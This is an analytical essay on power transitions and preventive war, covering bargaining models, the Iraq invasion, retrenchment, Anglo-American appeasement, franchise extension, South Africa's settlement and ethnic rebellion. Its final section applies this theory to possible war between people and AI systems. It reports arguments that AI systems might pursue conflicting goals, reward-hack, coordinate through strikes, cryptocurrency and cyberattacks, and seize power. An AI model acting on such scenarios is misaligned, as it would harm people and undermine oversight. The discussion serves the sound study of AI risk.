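A longer list of cases would still be skewed, because states act on what they foresee. A declining state that expects a disastrous war may concede early, and a rising one may keep quiet about its growth or hold back from arming. Some of the most dangerous shifts in power therefore never happen, or happen after so many concessions that nobody later calls them dangerous. The transitions recorded as crises are disproportionately those in which foresight failed. Counting them overstates the risk in an average transition, while the peaceful ones are weak evidence of what would have happened if neither side had been careful.

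Nuclear weapons make the older cases harder to apply. Levy counts three great power wars in the twentieth century and arguably none since 1945, the longest such peace in 500 years. One possible exception is the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950. In Allison's list, 12 of the 14 rivalries that began before the nuclear age ended in war, and neither of the two later ones did. Organski, however, held that nuclear weapons did nothing to deter war.

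The bargaining model predicts a long nuclear peace, because a nuclear war would destroy so much. But two cases are not enough to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of other changes. Germany's neighbours in the 1990s were fellow democracies and allies with shared markets, and they probably would not have attacked it even if nuclear weapons had never existed.

Scholars also disagree about which wars to count. Randall Schweller's *Broken Cycle* (2026) recognises four hegemonic wars, meaning wars that ended with power and leadership concentrated again in new hands: the Italian Wars, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the Second World War. It excludes the First World War, the standard example in the literature on power transitions, because that war produced no new leader.

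### Hidden weapons and the invasion of Iraq

States choose whether to arm, whereas economies mostly grow without the government deciding to become more powerful than a rival. Debs and Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, argue that this choice changes the motive for preventive war. If a state can see its rival's preparations, it can threaten to attack before they are finished. The rival foresees the attack and does not arm, so neither a power shift nor a war occurs. They conclude that preventive war can then occur only if the state is uncertain whether its rival is arming.

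A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A weak state would spend 3 on a weapons programme and gain 10 in later concessions from a strong state. The strong state would lose 2 in a preventive war, which always destroys the programme. If the strong state can see everything, it will attack any programme, because losing 2 is better than conceding 10. The weak state therefore never starts one, and they stay at peace.

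Now suppose the strong state cannot see the programme until the weapons are ready. If the weak state never armed, the strong state would have no reason to attack, and the weak state could then arm safely. If the weak state always armed, the strong state would always attack, and the weak state would do better to save the 3 it spends on arming. In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. The weak state arms 20 percent of the time, which makes the strong state's expected loss from waiting (0.2 × 10) equal to its cost of war. The strong state attacks 70 percent of the time, which leaves a 30 percent chance that arming pays off and makes the weak state's expected gain from arming (0.3 × 10) equal to the cost of arming. The harm that war does to the weak state doesn't affect these percentages, because it suffers that harm whether or not it has armed.

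In this example, four out of five wars are against a state that is not arming. If the attacker lost 5 instead of 2 by fighting a preventive war, the weak state would arm half the time, and only half the wars would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to strike states that are not arming. The threat of an easy war deters most potential targets from arming, but the strong state still cannot tell which ones it has deterred.

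Iraq in 2003 is their main example. Its economy was a tiny fraction of America's, so no power transition was in sight and Organski's theory does little to explain the war. The American government feared a different sudden shift in power, in which Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons and the United States could no longer attack it without unacceptable losses. It had grounds for suspicion, because inspectors after the 1991 war had found a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence had supposed. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no evidence that the programme had resumed. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

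Iraq could not prove its innocence by denying that it had a weapons programme. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes a similar point about Iran, which insists that its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say the same if it were building a bomb. Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, because the uncertainty that worried Washington helped to deter Iran.

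The invasion does not fit the model perfectly. Inspectors were reducing the uncertainty month by month, which should have weakened the case for war, yet the United States attacked while they were still at work. Supporters of the war answered that Iraq could restart its weapons programs once the inspectors had left and the sanctions had ended. Better information about Iraq's current activities could not have solved this commitment problem. The shock of the September 2001 attacks and the wish to overthrow Saddam Hussein for other reasons also mattered. Uncertainty explains why the United States could attack a state that was not arming, but it probably wasn't sufficient to cause the war.

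The argument also does not carry over directly to economic growth. The threat of war is much less likely to make a government give up growth than a secret weapons programme, because ending the programme saves money while giving up growth would keep its people poor. Growth is also usually visible, but a rival cannot tell from it what the wealth will later pay for.

### How much the counts support

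The figures conflict less than they appear to because they are fractions of different things. In Organski and Kugler's data, half of the overtakings were followed by war within periods of about twenty years. A pair of states that ran the same risk in three successive periods would have an 88 percent chance of at least one war, so Allison's 75 percent for longer rivalries does not indicate a higher risk per period than their 50 percent. Lebow and Valentino count completed transitions, many of which followed a war that had already severely weakened one of the states. None of these figures gives the probability that a new transition will end in war, and all the high ones are based mainly on European great powers before 1945.

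There is somewhat better evidence about the conditions under which transitions lead to war. Bell and Johnson's result supports the claim that states are more likely to attack rivals whose prospects are improving, and it does not depend on anyone's list of famous rivalries. Lemke and Werner's result suggests that parity is more dangerous when the challenger is arming faster than the leading state, although their measure cannot distinguish discontent from fear. Nobody has shown that the moment of overtaking is especially dangerous after accounting for expectations, allies and the cost of war. Great powers have overtaken one another peacefully even without nuclear weapons, most famously when the United States overtook Britain.

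## How declining states and ruling groups have given ground peacefully

A declining state that decides against war may still have more colonies, allies and quarrels than it can afford. It can borrow and hope its position improves, or it can cut back. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent call cutting back retrenchment, which they define as an "intentional reduction in the overall cost of a state's foreign policy" (quoted in Parham 2024). A government might bring troops home, leave an ally to guard a distant region, shift spending from the army to industry, or settle an old dispute on the other side's terms.

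### Great powers that slipped in the ranking

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) ranked the great powers by their share of economic output since 1870 and found 18 cases in which one lost a place and stayed down for at least five years. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their policy brief on the study, reports that the declining state retrenched in at least 11 of these cases and perhaps 15. War broke out around the time of the overtaking in one to four of them.

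MacDonald and Parent's cases give a war rate of 6 to 22 percent, far below the 75 percent in Allison's list. The two rates are hard to compare, because MacDonald and Parent included changes of rank that nobody at the time found alarming and counted only wars that occurred close to the change in rank.

Over five years, declining great powers cut their military personnel by 0.8 percent and raised their military spending by 2.2 percent, while the average great power that was not declining added 2.1 percent to its personnel and 8.4 percent to its spending. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements.

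States that fell faster retrenched more. This fits poorly with Levy's expectation that rapid decline would strengthen the motive for preventive war. But Levy was writing about decline that leaders see coming, whereas these states were already losing rank, and the best moment to fight had often passed.

According to the brief, six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their rank, while none of the three that did not retrench did so. MacDonald and Parent take this as a sign that retrenchment works. But even if retrenching made no difference, all six recoveries would fall among those 15 states about 27 percent of the time. The evidence that retrenchment is common is much stronger than the evidence that it restores a state's position.

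MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book on decline has 16 cases instead of 18, and none involves the United States or China. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), the historian Philip Zelikow objects to measuring decline by economic output alone. He points out that this leaves out America in the 1970s and China during the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved. It also leaves out Germany's fear of decline in 1914, the most important omission for the theory of preventive war.

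Zelikow would rather count the periods in which a country debated its own decline, and thinks this larger set of cases would still support the main argument. The Chinese examples are mixed. During the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. A few years later, after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States.

The cases also group together losses of very different sizes. Defense One (2018) notes that some declining states were hegemons and others were middling powers. A country that slips from fourth place to fifth gives up much less than one that loses first place, and what it loses may not be worth fighting for.

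Even a successful retrenchment can endanger peace. After losing a war to Japan and suffering a revolution in 1905, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its finances. By 1912 its national income was 97 percent of Britain's. This recovery was part of the growth that frightened German leaders before 1914. According to Zelikow, it also made Russian ministers more willing to take a hard line in the July crisis.

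### How rising states treat declining ones

A state that retrenches wisely can still suffer if its rival exploits its weakness. Shifrinson (2020), in *Partnership or Predation?*, argues that rising states often support declining ones instead. Their choice depends first on whether the declining state could help them against other great powers. Defence-in-Depth's *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (2018) explains that supporting a state that offers no such help wastes resources and may preserve a future obstacle. The declining state's military strength then determines how far the rising state goes in supporting or exploiting it. The Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* describes the four resulting strategies.

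| | Declining state is still strong | Declining state is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against other great powers | Bolstering: limited support at low cost | Strengthening: a determined effort to keep it a great power |
| Not useful | Weakening: gradual and limited pressure | Relegation: an intense effort to end its standing as a great power |

Shifrinson tests this on Britain in the late 1940s and the Soviet Union from the mid-1980s. The United States lent Britain money, included it in the Marshall Plan and joined it in NATO, because Britain could help contain the Soviet Union. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the Soviet Union first tried to draw Britain away from the United States and later tried to weaken Britain.

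The Soviet case is less comforting for declining states. As War on the Rocks describes the theory, Moscow could not help Washington against other great powers because there were none left, so Washington's best policy was to weaken Moscow to whatever extent it could not resist. By this logic, cooperating would not have protected Moscow. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO, the alliance built to oppose the Soviet Union. The decline was remarkably peaceful between the superpowers, but it ended with the Soviet Union's dissolution.

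But American policy was not purely predatory. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted to break up the Soviet Union as fast as possible. Shifrinson leaves domestic politics out of the theory to keep it simple, although Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that he sometimes brings them back in. The Soviet Union fell apart largely because its republics wanted to leave, which a theory about how outsiders treat a declining state cannot explain.

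### When giving way deters other rivals

In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) defines appeasement as making unilateral concessions in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. The usual argument against such concessions is that they invite more demands, from the same rival or from others who are watching. Treisman accepts that a state with several rivals has to worry about its reputation, but shows that fighting can make the problem worse.

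Suppose an empire faces two challengers, one after the other. Each dispute is worth 12, and each side loses 10 if they fight. Fighting once also weakens the empire so much that a second victory would bring it only 6.

If the empire fights the first challenger, it comes out 2 ahead. It then won't fight again, because it would spend 10 to gain 6. The second challenger sees this and takes what it wants, so the empire ends up with 2 in total. If the empire instead gives in to the first challenger, it loses the first 12 but keeps its full strength, and fighting the second would leave it 2 ahead. The second challenger would lose 22 in such a fight, the 12 in dispute plus the 10 spent on fighting. It therefore backs down if it thinks there is at least a 55 percent chance that the empire would resist (0.55 × 22 is about 12). The empire then keeps 12 without fighting.

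Giving in does not ruin the empire's reputation in this example. Even a strong empire would do the same, so the second challenger learns nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a state that yields over something minor has not shown that it would yield over something vital.

Spain is one of two empires that Treisman contrasts. Around 1615 it was Europe's leading power and had made peace with England and a truce with the Dutch. From 1618 its new ministers treated every crisis as a test of Spanish prestige. The count-duke of Olivares warned that if Milan, Flanders or Germany were lost, the rest of the monarchy would follow. About fifty years of war emptied the treasury, set off revolts at home and left Spain "the sick man of Europe". Plague and economic depression also did damage. Treisman presents the two cases as illustrations of his argument, not tests of it.

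Appeasement has also failed, notoriously in the 1930s. Britain could not defend itself against Germany, Italy and Japan together, as its chiefs of staff warned in December 1937, so reducing the number of enemies seemed sensible. But Hitler wanted far more than he asked for at any one time, and the concessions made Germany stronger. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications in 1938, and Germany took over its arms factories the following spring. In the example with two challengers, a state that concedes gives up 12 and the challenger grows no stronger. If the concession also improved the challenger's odds in the next dispute, the challenger could use them to demand more, which is Fearon's salami problem.

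### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1903

Britain's concessions to the United States are the best-known case of appeasement that worked. The American economy had passed Britain's in the 1870s, but the Royal Navy was still far larger than the American fleet.

The first dispute was over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. In December 1895, a few weeks after Britain rejected American demands for arbitration, President Grover Cleveland told Congress that an American commission should determine the line and that the United States should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. By November 1896 Britain had agreed to arbitrate, and so had accepted that Washington could intervene in a British border dispute in South America. Britain lost little land, because in 1899 the tribunal gave British Guiana about nine-tenths of the disputed territory, although Venezuela kept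 the mouth of the Orinoco River.

The second dispute concerned a canal through Central America. Under a treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could build one under its exclusive control or fortify it. Britain first agreed in 1900 that the United States could build a canal without fortifying it. The Senate wanted more, and a second treaty in 1901 left the Americans free to fortify it. The treaty still required the United States to let ships of all nations use the canal on equal terms. In 1912 Congress broke that promise by exempting American coastal shipping from tolls. Britain protested, though by then it had little means of forcing the Americans to back down. In 1914 President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption.

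The third dispute was over the coast of southern Alaska, where gold had made access to the Yukon valuable. President Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to the area in 1902. The following year a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the British judge Lord Alverstone considered the boundary. Alverstone sided with the Americans on the main question, which cut Canada off from the heads of the inlets. Canada received two of the four disputed islands, and the two Canadian members refused to sign the award. Canadians therefore bore much of the loss from British appeasement, though they had little say in it.

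By 1906 Britain had withdrawn its regular garrison from Halifax and largely left the western Atlantic to the American navy. It kept Canada, its Caribbean colonies, its trade, and its command of the seas closer to home.

Historians and political scientists explain the outcome in several ways. Treisman stresses Britain's other enemies. The Boer War, which began in October 1899, eventually tied down 300,000 British troops in South Africa, and a quarrel with America would have exposed the rest of the empire. This explanation fits the canal treaties well, but it cannot explain the Venezuelan concession, which Britain made three years before the war, or the Alaskan award, which came a year after the war ended.

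The dates also fit poorly with the many accounts that emphasise Germany. In 1896 the British worried more about France and Russia, whose combined battle fleets were almost as large as the Royal Navy. Germany didn't pass its first major naval law until 1898. It mattered more by 1903, yet in the winter of 1902 the British and German navies jointly blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts. Britain certainly had more dangerous rivals than the United States throughout the period, but the one that worried it most changed from year to year.

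Distance helped keep the peace in two ways. American power in the Caribbean did not threaten London as a German fleet in the North Sea later would, and Britain could hardly have defended Canada's long border against an American army. Distance had not prevented war between the two countries in 1812, but American growth had since made a war over Canada much harder for Britain to win.

Trade and investment gave both Britain and the United States a reason to avoid war. The United States supplied much of Britain's wheat, and British investors owned large amounts of American railway stock. When they sold after President Cleveland's 1895 message on Venezuela, share prices in New York fell sharply. But trade did not prevent war between Britain and Germany, which were among each other's best customers in 1914.

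Shared language and institutions are the most popular explanation for why Britain gave ground peacefully to the United States. In January 1896 Arthur Balfour, later prime minister, said that war with the United States would have something of the unnatural horror of a civil war. Such feelings made concessions easier to defend at home. They had not prevented the War of 1812 or a serious war scare in 1861, though both countries had become more democratic since. We cannot tell from this case which explanation matters most, because the United States was at once more distant, more democratic and less threatening than Germany.

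The concessions did not set off a cascade of further demands. France did not conclude that Britain would give way everywhere. When a French expedition reached Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, Britain prepared its fleet for war and the French withdrew. The United States did not go on to demand Canada, although it could probably have taken it.

### Why an elite might give away the vote

Rival states usually cannot change the rules for making later decisions, but groups within one country can, and courts, parliaments and police may then enforce the change. During the nineteenth century, most Western elites extended the vote to people who went on to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a solution to a commitment problem.

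In their model, a rich elite holds power and a poor majority can sometimes threaten revolution. The elite can offer money, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so they may revolt while they can. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set taxes themselves, even in years when they can't threaten revolution.

In a hypothetical society with an average income of 100 per person, the poor are four-fifths of people and have 50 each, while the rich have 300 each. If the poor have the vote, they tax all income at 40 percent and share the proceeds equally among everyone, which leaves each poor person with 70 and each rich person with 220. If the poor revolt, they seize everything, but half of it is destroyed, so each of them gets 62.5 a year from then on and the rich get nothing. People value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's.

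If the poor can threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, a promise of transfers is worth little to them. They would get 70 during a crisis and 50 in other years, or about 54 a year after discounting. They would do better by revolting, so only giving them the vote can prevent a revolution. If they can threaten one in eight years out of ten, transfers at the same rate are worth about 66 a year, and the elite can keep its monopoly on power by paying them. Between these two cases, the elite may be able to use transfers to delay a revolution if the poor expect to win the vote in a later crisis.

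So a well-organised opposition can make democracy less likely, because it can hold the elite to its promises. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, was a pioneer of the welfare state. Germany is an imperfect example, since nearly all adult men could already vote for its national parliament. But the chancellor answered to the emperor, so their votes gave them limited power.

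The British figures broadly fit the theory. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Gini coefficients for income in England and Wales of 0.400 in 1823, 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War accounts for much of that increase.

The individual steps fit the model less well. In the model, giving the vote to only part of the population is useless unless the poor become a majority of voters, but after the 1832 reform fewer than one in five men could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations, that elites' values became more egalitarian, that rival factions wanted new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. They think the threat of revolution was the main reason elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave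 the poor the vote. In 1867, however, Britain's Conservatives and Liberals were also plainly competing for credit.

In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) note that some extensions of the vote were peaceful, which is hard to explain if a wider vote simply takes power from the elite. They argue that a small electorate tempts politicians to buy support with favours, while a large one gives them a reason to provide public goods such as clean water. Most of the elite might therefore gain from reform even without a threat of revolution. A ruling group that benefits from sharing power sacrifices much less, so how much this history shows about graceful decline depends partly on whether Lizzeri and Persico are right.

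Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that new voters are difficult to exclude once they have parties. The American South shows that a determined group may exclude them despite the difficulty. Black men there gained the vote after the Civil War, and Louisiana still had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. After a new state constitution imposed literacy and property tests, it had 1,342 in 1904. Giving people decision-making power is harder to reverse than giving them a payment, provided that someone is willing to enforce the change.

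### South Africa, 1990 to 1996

In South Africa, the promises came instead from the group gaining power. The white minority, about one person in eight, was giving up its monopoly on power and wanted assurance that the majority would not later take everything else.

South African President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990 and released Nelson Mandela nine days later. Sanctions, debt and unrest had damaged the economy, but the army was undefeated. In March 1992 nearly 69 percent of white voters supported continuing the negotiations. The government could still have fought for years, and the ANC could have made the country ungovernable, so both could avoid heavy losses by settling.

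De Klerk's National Party first sought a permanent share of power with something close to a veto. In 1992 Joe Slovo, a communist leader allied with the ANC, suggested "sunset clauses", guarantees that would expire. The interim constitution of 1993 followed this approach. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportionate number of cabinet posts until 1999, and a party with at least 80 could name a deputy president. In the April 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party 82, so de Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. His party had seats in the cabinet but could not block its decisions.

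Guarantees let South Africa's existing public servants keep their jobs and pensions, which mattered because they could have sabotaged the new government. The interim constitution also promised amnesty for politically motivated crimes, but Parliament later made this conditional on full disclosure to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission.

The two sides also agreed on 34 principles that the permanent constitution would have to respect. A new Constitutional Court would check the text, so the winners of the election could not write whatever they liked. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. By then the National Party had left the government, three years before its guaranteed place would have expired.

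The property clause outlasted the shared cabinet. It allows the state to expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform, but requires "just and equitable" compensation, with market value as only one factor. Changing the clause requires two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. In December 2021 the ANC tried to amend it to allow expropriation without compensation and won 204 votes, 63 too few. A law that President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025 allows expropriation without payment in some circumstances, so the strength of the protection is still in dispute.

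White South Africans lost control of the presidency, the cabinet, parliament and the army, and kept most of their wealth. In the 2011 census, the average white household earned about six times as much as the average black household. A government audit in 2017 found that white owners held 72 percent of the farmland belonging to individuals. This was a large concession by the majority in exchange for peace, and many South Africans now think their negotiators conceded too much.

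Political violence killed around 14,000 people during South Africa's transition between 1990 and 1994, many of them in fighting between supporters of the ANC and the Inkatha Freedom Party. The case counts as peaceful only because the ruling minority and the rising majority avoided the civil war that many had expected.

Zimbabwe shows how similar guarantees can fail. The 1979 settlement reserved 20 of 100 parliamentary seats for the white minority for seven years and protected property for ten. Both guarantees lasted about as long as intended. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's white-owned commercial farms. South Africa's property clause had no expiry date and a stronger court to enforce it, but the country's economy also depended more on investors who would have fled if the government had seized property. Two countries are too few to tell whether the law or the need to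 keep investors did more to protect property.

### Groups that lost power and fought

Successful settlements are famous partly because they are surprising. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) covers the whole range of cases. With the help of nearly a hundred experts, it records how much executive power each politically relevant ethnic group held in 155 countries in every year from 1946 to 2005. It identifies 146 occasions on which an armed organisation began a conflict with the government in a group's name, counting only conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year.

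| Group's position | Share of years in which a conflict began |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy only | 0.24% |
| No power, but no targeted discrimination | 0.60% |
| Targeted discrimination | 0.93% |
| Self-declared separatist rule | 3.99% |

Recently losing power was more dangerous than simply lacking it. Groups whose position had worsened in the previous two years were about 5.3 times as likely to see a rebellion in their name, after allowing for factors such as the group's size, past conflicts and the country's wealth. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 11, but the effect remained when Cederman and colleagues compared groups only within the same country, counted only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, or changed the two-year window.

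The average chance of a new conflict was only 0.46 percent a year, and 5.3 times that is about 2.4 percent. Most groups that lost power did not rebel in the following two years, at least not on a scale large enough to be counted.

The data provide much less evidence about groups that agreed to share power and kept part of it. Such groups rarely rebelled, and Cederman and colleagues found only two non-secessionist cases that followed a recent loss, the 1984 coup attempt in Cameroon and a 1991 coup in Togo. Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, had favoured his own ethnic group for decades. He accepted power sharing in 1991, and his supporters in the army launched the coup later that year even though they were still the senior partner.

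The study also combines losses of power through elections, negotiated settlements, purges and foreign invasions. Sunni Arabs dominated the Iraqi state until 2003, when the American-led occupation dismissed senior members of the ruling party and dissolved the army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without work. An insurgency followed within months. South Africa had guaranteed its officials' jobs and kept the old army's soldiers in a new, combined force. The difference in treatment probably mattered, but so did the invasion itself, and the study's figures do not separate their effects.

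### Conditions that recur in the peaceful cases

| Condition | Where it appears | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The losing group keeps a share of office or rules its own region | South Africa until 1996, and many ethnic groups | Comparison of thousands of group-years by Cederman and colleagues, though safer groups may also be the ones that governments include |
| The declining party yields on lesser matters and protects vital ones | Britain, Russia after 1905 | MacDonald and Parent show that cutting back is common, but not that it prevents war |
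| The rising party needs the declining one or would find it hard to crush | Britain in the 1940s, South Africa | A few detailed case studies, mainly Shifrinson's |
| The declining party has a more dangerous rival elsewhere | Britain around 1900, China around 1970 | A formal model by Treisman and a few histories |
| Voters or courts can enforce the terms later | Britain's franchise, South Africa's property clause | A formal model by Acemoglu and Robinson and a handful of countries, with Louisiana and Zimbabwe against it |
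| The losing group keeps its private wealth | South Africa | Essentially one story |
| The two sides share a language and similar institutions | Britain and the United States | Essentially one story |

Only the first condition rests on a comparison between groups that fought and groups that did not. The evidence for the others comes mostly from cases that scholars chose because they ended peacefully, so nobody knows how often the same conditions were present before a war. Britain and Germany traded extensively and had closely related royal families in 1914, but they still went to war. If they had stayed at peace, historians would very likely have cited both facts as reasons.

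In the peaceful cases, the side that gave ground was also still able to fight, and the table cannot separate this feature from the others. Britain in 1896 and the South African government in 1990 both made concessions when they could still have fought a long and destructive war. Slovo defended the sunset clauses by arguing that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy. In Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), the white government fought until 1979 and settled when it was close to losing, for guarantees that lasted ten years at most.

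## Whether the causes of preventive war apply between people and AI systems

The wars and settlements described so far were all between groups of people. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025), a philosopher who also co-wrote the proposal for private-law rights, asks whether the same reasoning applies between people and AI systems. He accepts that war wastes resources and that most opponents settle, but he expects three obstacles to a settlement to be unusually large in this case. First, the two sides would disagree about who would win. Second, AI systems would keep getting more powerful, so people could not trust them to stick to a bargain. Third, once fighting began, the two sides would lack focal points, which are conspicuous stopping places (such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas) that let enemies limit a war without negotiating.

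The argument covers AI systems that can replace human workers across much of the economy, reason strategically, and have roughly as much power as people. Goldstein assumes both sides mostly act rationally, and calls this a worst-case analysis because it suggests war could happen even if neither side blundered.

The power shift is the obstacle that could lead people to start a preventive war. For growing AI-held wealth to have that effect, four things would have to be true:

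1. AI systems act as a party whose aims conflict with people's.
2. Greater wealth gives them a better chance of winning a war.
3. That chance rises by a lot compared with what a war would destroy.
4. Neither side can bind itself to a deal.

### Whether AI systems would act as one party

Goldstein gives two main reasons to expect the goals of AI systems to conflict with those of people. First, developers shape a system's goals indirectly, by rewarding it during training. The system may learn the wrong goal because the reward poorly matched what developers wanted, or it may learn a goal that produces good behavior in training but not elsewhere. Second, more resources and more freedom of action would help a system achieve almost any goal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne defend the claim that AI and human goals will conflict against a critic who finds it plausible that people will succeed in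 giving powerful systems human values.

In a comment on Leong's post, Matthew Barnett objected that language models already pick up human values from human writing and usually do what a user meant. Leonard Dung replied that a system can understand what people value without sharing it. Dung also pointed to reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score by means its developers did not want.

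The bargaining model does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. AI-held wealth by definition serves AI systems' own ends, and two parties have something to fight over whenever both want more of the same resources. Whether AI systems could act together matters more.

Goldstein thinks AI systems could compete with human states without a full government, provided they could make enough decisions collectively. They could vote online, pool money in cryptocurrency and punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks. Cooperation might begin with AI workers going on strike. Later, AI systems might jointly fund research that improves them all, then pay for police forces to protect them from hostile people and rogue systems, and finally collect taxes by force. Very large AI-run corporations might reach a similar position without these steps.

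AI systems could also fight without a state of their own. Most wars today are civil wars, and in Goldstein's variant people and AI systems resemble two ethnic groups in one country, with AI systems having few rights. Loosely coordinated systems might wage a guerrilla war. The danger would be greatest in a country with a weak government, where victory could give them their first state. Such an uprising would not be a preventive war, because the rising party would start it over its treatment. In past ethnic conflicts, rebellion was more common after discrimination and after a recent loss of power. That gives some reason to worry about both sides, since AI systems would have few rights and people would be losing power.

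Barnett expects rival AI systems to check one another. The power needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology, just as a gun gives its owner little advantage once everyone else has one. He argues that by the time small groups can build very capable systems, there will already be many others with a stake in stopping a takeover. He also points out that one could pick out a group of people who together control over 99 percent of the world's wealth. They do not seize the rest, largely because they are not organised as a group, and AI systems may not be organised as one either.

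AI systems would not necessarily side with one another just because they are all AI systems, but rivals can restrain each other and still rob a third party. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, and they preserved the balance of power between them by dividing up all of Poland. Competition between AI systems would protect people only if some of those systems stood to lose when others took people's property.

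People would also have to act as a single party to fight a preventive war, and they may find this harder than AI systems do. If one country shut down its AI systems on its own, it would fall behind every country that kept theirs. Goldstein mentions that a common scapegoat might unite people. Leaders facing mass unemployment could find it convenient to blame AI systems and attack them, much as some scholars think Argentina's government invaded the Falklands in 1982 to distract from trouble at home.

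### Wars with people and AI systems on both sides

Barnett doubts that a war would have all people on one side and all AI systems on the other. A more familiar possibility is a war between two countries, each with its own people, companies and AI systems. The theory of preventive war applies directly to that case. A country that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage from AI systems has a reason to attack before that happens, whether or not any AI system has goals of its own.

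Such a war could speed up people's decline relative to AI systems, and it would not be an attempt to stop that decline. Neither country could safely shut down its own systems while the other kept using AI systems to fight. Each would probably give its systems more weapons and factories, and supervise them less. Egypt's sultans came to depend in this way on the Mamluks, an army of slave soldiers who killed the sultan in 1250 and took over the state.

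A mixed war could also break out within a country. Shareholders who live on dividends from AI companies might oppose a shutdown that unemployed workers demanded, and AI systems that depended on those companies would have reason to help the shareholders. Comparing the total wealth of people with that of AI systems would not help predict such a war, because no one who could decide to fight would control either total.

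### Whether wealth would become military power

Goldstein writes about growing capabilities, not growing wealth, and gives three reasons to expect the power of AI systems to increase. The first is that language models' errors fall predictably as developers use more data and computing power, a pattern described by scaling laws. The second is that some skills, called emergent capabilities, appear suddenly as models get larger. The third is that using AI systems to help improve AI systems could set off a cycle in which each improvement speeds up the next.

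Wealth matters because it buys computing power, but the return on that spending is uncertain. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by 10 percent. Spending a thousand times as much would then cut the error by 27 percent (1 − 0.9³), and nobody knows how much that would improve a system's chance of winning a war. Goldstein similarly points out that no formula converts a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a probability of victory.

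Improvements in AI would also strengthen people who had AI systems on their side. People's chance of winning a war would fall only if the systems they could not control grew stronger relative to the ones they could control. The balance of power might therefore depend more on how many capable systems remain loyal than on how fast AI advances.

How much power wealth gives AI systems also depends on its form. A government can freeze a bank account or cancel shares in a day, so an AI system with a trillion dollars in bank deposits and shares might have almost no means of defending them. The same sum in power stations, chip factories and robots that only AI systems know how to run would be much harder to take. A system with no money could also be dangerous if it controlled an electricity grid. The link between wealth and power is therefore weakest while AI systems hold ordinary financial assets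 under human law, and becomes much stronger once they own and run the machinery that keeps an economy going.

### Whether the shift would be large compared with the cost of war

Goldstein considers sudden jumps in capability among the most dangerous shifts, partly because Fearon showed that bargaining can prevent war when power changes smoothly. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are common. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them appear only because the tests give no credit for answers that are nearly right.

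But smooth progress would be less reassuring than Goldstein suggests. Fearon's result is about one side handing over power piece by piece. AI systems could grow stronger without people conceding anything, and then a slow, steady shift can also lead to war if both sides are patient enough.

The less damage a war would do, the smaller the shift in power that can cause it. That damage would probably change as much as the balance of power. Shutting down AI systems might do people little harm while most businesses could still manage without them, but it could be ruinous once those systems ran the hospitals, farms and power grids.

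The following table uses invented numbers. The resources at stake are worth 1, and the third column gives the fraction of that value that people would lose if they switched off the systems they had defeated.

| Stage | AI systems' chance of winning | Lost if people win | What people can expect from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 2% | 0.93 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0.49 |
| Late | 60% | 70% | 0.12 |

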